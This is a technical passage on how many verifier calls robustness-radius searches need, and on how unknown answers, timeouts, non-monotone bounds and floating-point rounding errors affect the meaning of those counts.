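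Images are also too far apart to merge directly. Even the two most similar MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in at least one pixel, so a box around both balls would contain many images that belong to neither. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen's verifier, BaVerLy, therefore merges the balls partway through the network, where images of the same class tend to look more alike:

1. Group images that activate nearly the same ReLUs.
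2. For each ball separately, compute bounds up to a chosen layer.
3. Solve one mixed-integer program for the remaining layers, with a switch for each ball that selects its bounds. If the program finds no counterexample, every ball in the group is safe.
4. If it finds a possible counterexample, the switches show which ball it came from. Verify that ball separately, remove it from the group and continue with the rest.

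A group of four balls takes one joint call if none is suspect. If one is suspect, the group takes three calls, because the solver must test that ball separately and then make another joint call for the rest. With two suspect balls it takes five calls, one more than testing all four separately. The repeated joint calls are usually quick, though, because the solver continues from where it stopped.

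Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compared BaVerLy with MIPVerify, a complete mixed-integer verifier, on 20 sets of 100 images of the same class. BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average, with speedups ranging from 1.4 to 4.1 times. It did best on images of the digit 1 with a fully connected network, where 96 of 100 balls were safe and it took 6 hours instead of 24. For the digit 2 on the same network, only 79 of 90 correctly classified images had safe balls, and the speedup was 1.5 times.

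Merging directly at the input proved at most two balls safe within a limit of ten hours for 100 images, while BaVerLy settled all 98 correctly classified images in 1.4 hours. BaVerLy also learns which group size proves the most balls per second, much as Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's VeeP chooses the length of its steps. Choosing group sizes at random instead made the analysis take 1.5 to 4.5 times as long.

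Larger sets contain more images that resemble each other and give BaVerLy more chances to learn. In a test with a very small radius, the average time per ball was already about half as long with 100 images as with 10.

### Calls and rounds

Making several calls at once reduces the number of rounds but usually takes more calls, as in the parallel searches for critical radii on MNIST networks. With 256 candidate radii, bisection takes 8 rounds of one call each, while a search that makes three calls at a time takes 4 rounds and 12 calls. Testing all the radii above 0 at once takes 1 round and 255 calls.

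If every call takes equally long, the number of rounds determines how long the user waits, and the number of calls determines how much computing time the search uses. If calls differ in length, each round takes as long as its slowest call. For the opening example, where r is 3 and proofs take 100 times as long as refutations, the results are:

| Search | Calls | Rounds | Waiting time (seconds) | Computing time (seconds) |
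|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 4 | 4 | 202 | 202 |
| Scan down from 15 | 13 | 13 | 112 | 112 |
| Three calls at a time | 6 | 2 | 101 | 303 |
| All 15 at once | 15 | 1 | 100 | 312 |

The search with three calls at a time first refutes radii 4, 8 and 12 in 1 second, then proves radii 1, 2 and 3 safe in 100 seconds. Testing all 15 radii at once halves the number of rounds but saves only 1 second, because the proofs still take 100 seconds.

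Parallel calls save time only if the machine has capacity for them. FaVeX's verifier already solves up to 2,000 subproblems at once on a single GPU, so three calls sharing that GPU would probably slow each other down. Calls in the same round also can't reuse each other's finished work. In the example, bisection can use conflicts found at radius 8 when it tests radius 4, but the parallel search can't, because it tests both radii at once.

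### What to report beside the count

A mean call time is not enough to predict how long another search will take. In the opening example, the mean is about 50 seconds for bisection and 9 seconds for the scan, even though both use the same verifier on the same network. Call times also vary widely with real verifiers. On one of the networks that Bosman, Liu and colleagues tested, calls without warm-starting averaged 538 seconds with a standard deviation of 859. Papers should report the distribution of call times separately for proofs and refutations, along with the number of each.

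For parallel searches, papers should also report the number of rounds and how many calls can run at once. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) gives the average time and average number of calls for its parallel search and for an ordinary dichotomic search. It also states that the parallel search had 60 processor cores and the dichotomic search had 2, so readers can judge how much of any speedup came from the extra hardware.

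If calls reuse earlier work, a paper should state what they reuse and give the times with and without reuse. Reporting how often the stored information was useful also helps. In Elsaleh and colleagues' radius searches, Marabou stored an average of 107 conflicts per image but used them to discard a subproblem or fix a ReLU's state only about eight times.

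## What does the count mean when the oracle gives up or errs?

Bisection finds one of N radii in ⌈log₂ N⌉ calls if the verifier always finishes and is always right. Real verifiers sometimes return "unknown" because their bounds are too loose or they run out of time, and occasionally they return a wrong answer.

### Bisecting with a third answer

Suppose the candidate radii are 0 to 15 and the critical radius is 9. The verifier proves every ball up to radius 6 safe, finds counterexamples from radius 12 upwards, and returns "unknown" from 7 to 11. A bisection that treats unknown as unsafe tests 8, 4, 6 and 7 and ends at 6. This certificate is valid because the ball of radius 6 is safe, but its radius is a third smaller than the critical radius.

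To find an upper limit, the search can run again and treat unknown as safe. It already has the answer for 8, so it tests 12, 10 and 11 and ends with 12 as the smallest refuted radius. After seven calls in total, we know that the critical radius is at least 6 and less than 12. The two searches always share their first call, so finding both limits takes at most 2⌈log₂ N⌉ − 1 calls.

More calls to the same verifier can't narrow this bracket, because the verifier would return "unknown" again at every radius inside it. Narrowing it takes a better verifier, more time per call or a stronger attack. The gaps that Bosman and colleagues found in their traffic-sign searches are brackets of this kind.

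The share of robust images in a test set also lies between two bounds, the share that a verifier proves safe and the share on which attacks fail. Maleki and Adibi (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, give an MNIST example with an upper limit of 48%. A fast verifier proved 14% of the images safe, and a slower one with tighter bounds proved 22% in 156 minutes. Running the slower one only on the images that the fast one had not proved safe brought the share proved safe to 36% and took 72 minutes.

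The slower verifier failed to converge on some images, although in theory it should have proved everything that the faster one did. The percentages suggest that the two verifiers had no proved image in common. A search can therefore gain a lot by trying a second verifier after each unknown result, but its call count then includes calls to two different oracles and can be up to twice as high.

### When a larger region is easier to prove

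Every part of a safe region is safe, but a verifier that can prove the whole region safe can't necessarily prove a part of it safe. This can happen with CROWN, the bounding method on which α,β-CROWN builds, because of how it bounds max(0, z) from below. It uses a straight line through the origin as the lower bound. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) gives the rule for choosing the slope: 1 if the interval for z extends further above zero than below it, and 0 otherwise.

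For z between −1 and 2, the slope is 1 and the lower bound is −1. For z between −3 and 2, the slope is 0 and the lower bound is 0, which is exact, so the smaller interval has the worse bound.

Two ReLUs are enough for this to mislead a bisection. Let x = 0 and let the margin be

m = 0.5 + max(0, 1 − 2 max(0, z)).

The margin is never below 0.5, so every ball is safe. CROWN's lower bound on the margin is 1.5 − 2ε for radii ε below 1, and 0.5 for radii of 1 or more. CROWN therefore succeeds below 0.75, fails from 0.75 up to 1, and succeeds again from 1 onwards. A bisection between 0 and 2 tests radius 1 first, gets a proof, and converges towards 2. A bisection between 0 and 1.6 tests 0.8 first, gets the answer "unknown", and ends near 0.75.

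Better verifiers handle this example. According to *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026), α-CROWN can optimise the slope between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 works here. Splitting also helps, because the approximations become tighter as the parts shrink (*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, 2026). But a time limit can bring the problem back, since a verifier may finish on a large region and run out of time on a smaller one inside it.

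Unknown answers weaken claims that a box is maximal. The proof that one pass over the faces is enough needs a counterexample at every position where a face had to stop, and an unknown doesn't provide one. Suppose the margin is 0.5 + max(0, z), with x = 1 and the upper limit of z already at 2. A search that moves the lower limit down one step at a time stops at 0 because CROWN fails at −1, even though CROWN could prove the larger box from −3 to 2.

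The final box is still safe, but we know only that the verifier failed on the larger boxes the search tried. This is presumably why FAME, which uses an incomplete verifier, goes back to the start of its list after each success. I would call a box maximal only if every face has a counterexample just beyond it.

### A study with a 45-second limit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use α,β-CROWN to find circuits, small parts of a network that reproduce what the whole network does. Their main algorithm, a deletion scan, removes one component at a time and calls the verifier to check whether the circuit's output stays close to the full network's everywhere in the balls around a few images. The networks had 8 to 72 components, and each call could spend at most 45 seconds on branch and bound. Finding a circuit took from 3 minutes for TaxiNet, a network for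 taxiing aircraft, to 50 minutes for CIFAR-10.

Hadad and colleagues also checked circuits found by methods that give no guarantee. One set of checks varied the input, and another, called patching, varied the values that replace the removed components. The table gives the share of cases left out because a check timed out.

| Network | Varying the input | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 12% |
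| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 31% |
| Traffic signs | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| TaxiNet | 5% | 2% |

The 31% rate occurred even though those checks had a longer time limit of 120 seconds. These rates are for checks on finished circuits, and the rates for calls during the search could be quite different.

Leaving out timeouts can change the results a lot. One of the simpler methods sets removed components to zero, and Hadad and colleagues report that 46.4% of its CIFAR-10 circuits passed the patching check, or 32 of the 69 cases they kept. Out of all 100 cases, the share could be anywhere from 32% to 63%, depending on how many of the 31 that timed out would have passed.

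If the oracle times out during the search, the component being tested presumably stays in the circuit. The circuit is then still valid but may be larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues prove that if adding components never makes a valid circuit invalid, a single scan ends in a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking it. Otherwise, two components may cancel each other out, so that removing either one breaks the circuit but removing both does not.

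They also identify checks that meet the condition. But the scan tests whether α,β-CROWN finishes a proof in 45 seconds, and that result need not be monotone even when the underlying property is. Repeating the scan until nothing changes would catch some of the missed removals, but the number of calls can then grow with the square of the number of components.

### How the time limit changes what a count means

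If the verifier always finishes, the search makes the same calls and finds the same radius on a laptop as on a large GPU. But suppose each call has a limit of 45 seconds, and proving the ball of radius 8 safe takes 30 seconds on the GPU and 60 on the laptop. The search on the GPU then tries radius 12, while the search on the laptop treats the timeout as unsafe and tries radius 4. With 16 candidate radii, both searches still make four calls but end at different radii.

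So the answer can differ between machines even when the call count is the same. The time limit also caps the total time, so a faster machine tends to certify a larger radius rather than finish earlier.

Even within one paper, the same time limit can allow different amounts of work. Hadad and colleagues ran three of their networks on a large GPU and TaxiNet on two CPU cores. Limiting subproblems instead of seconds would make results easier to reproduce on another machine, although subproblems aren't comparable between verifiers.

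### Wrong answers from rounding

Computers store numbers with limited digits, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Verifiers add up huge numbers of terms. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that two research groups found complete verifiers that gave wrong proofs because of rounding.

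Verifiers still sometimes return wrong answers. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, ran several verifiers on nine small problems from the 2025 verification competition, with the built-in attacks switched off. These attacks often find a counterexample before the proof search starts. On a CPU, α,β-CROWN returned "safe" for two problems that have counterexamples. On a GPU, it repeated the error on one and returned "unknown" on the other. It had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the competition, where its attacks were switched on.

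A verifier can avoid such errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT does this on a CPU, but the software library it uses on a GPU doesn't support it. The GPU version gave false "safe" answers on the same two problems as α,β-CROWN. The CPU version gave none, but it finished only one of the nine problems within five minutes.

Careful rounding inside the verifier does not account for the rounding done by the deployed network. Szász and colleagues built MNIST networks with hidden switches triggered by the precision or order of the arithmetic. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when a GPU processed ten images at a time, but 0.11% when the same GPU processed them one by one.

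They then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. A verifier that covered every possible deployment would have proved none of the images safe. All ten configurations passed this test on the easiest network that was sensitive to order, and four passed on a harder one. None passed on the hardest, or on the networks sensitive to precision. (The switch in the hardest network never went off in the eight environments they tried, although some orders of addition would trigger it.)

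These networks were built to deceive, and an ordinary network probably changes its prediction between machines only where the margin is almost zero. But a search for the critical radius ends at inputs like these, because the largest safe ball contains inputs on which the network barely keeps its prediction. Rounding therefore matters more for the last few calls of a bisection than for a typical call.

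Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, the tools were right on 11% of them, wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest. About one in five definite answers was wrong, so these tools are poor oracles for now.

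Their study also shows how rounding can break a simple property. The function x/(1 + |x|) never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at 15 to about 0.9374999 at inputs a few millionths higher. A proof that relied on the exact function would miss this decrease.

### One false "safe" and how to catch it

Suppose the critical radius is 3, the candidates are again 0 to 15, and the verifier wrongly returns "safe" for the ball of radius 8. The search then tests 12, 10 and 9, gets a correct "no" each time, and ends at 8. Bisection never tests below a radius already marked safe, so no later answer can reveal the mistake.

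A wrong "unsafe" is easier to deal with, because running the network on the supposed counterexample exposes it.

Checking the final radius with a second verifier takes one more call and catches a false "safe". Earlier "safe" answers don't need checking, because if the ball of radius 8 is safe, so is every smaller ball. If the second verifier finds a counterexample, the search can restart below the counterexample's distance from the input.

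Finding a maximal box for an MNIST image can take 11,760 calls, but checking that the final box is safe takes only one more. To check that it is maximal, a user can save the counterexample that stopped each face and run the network on all of them, which takes no oracle calls.

The extra call may be the slowest, since the final region is only just safe. If the second verifier times out, the user can try a slightly smaller region and accept a weaker certificate.

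The second verifier also has to make different mistakes from the first. In Tsao and Talbot's test, the GPU version of PyRAT would have confirmed both of α,β-CROWN's false answers, but Marabou found counterexamples for both problems. No verifier that Szász and colleagues tested would have caught a false answer on their hardest network.

### Oracles that are wrong with a known probability

Statistical oracles such as PROVERO, which tests whether counterexamples in a region are rarer than a threshold, let the user choose the probability of error. If each call is wrong with probability at most δ, the chance that at least one of k calls is wrong is at most kδ, even if the errors are dependent. For eight calls with δ = 1%, this bound is 8%.

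To keep the total error at 1%, each of the eight calls must have an error of at most 0.125%. The number of samples PROVERO needs for a test grows in proportion to ln(1/δ), so each test takes about 45% more samples than a single test with an error of 1%. For 11,760 calls, each test would need about three times as many. The maximum number of calls must therefore be known before the search starts, because it determines how many samples each call must draw.

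Baluta and colleagues use the same rule inside PROVERO. One PROVERO call runs a series of tests, starting with those that need few samples, and divides the permitted error equally among them. With a threshold of 10%, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and a permitted error of 1%, there can be up to 19 tests, each with an error of about 0.05%. If the true fraction of counterexamples is 30%, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples, while estimating the fraction directly to the same tolerance would take over 55 million.

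Baluta and colleagues suggest searching for the largest radius at which counterexamples stay below the threshold. Bisection can miss it even if every answer is correct, because the fraction of counterexamples can fall as a ball grows. Suppose there is one feature, x is 0, and only inputs between 3 and 4 get a different class. Counterexamples make up 12.5% of the ball of radius 4, but only about 6% of the ball of radius 8. With a threshold of 10%, a bisection between 0 and 16 gets a yes at radius 8, so it moves up and never tests radius 4.
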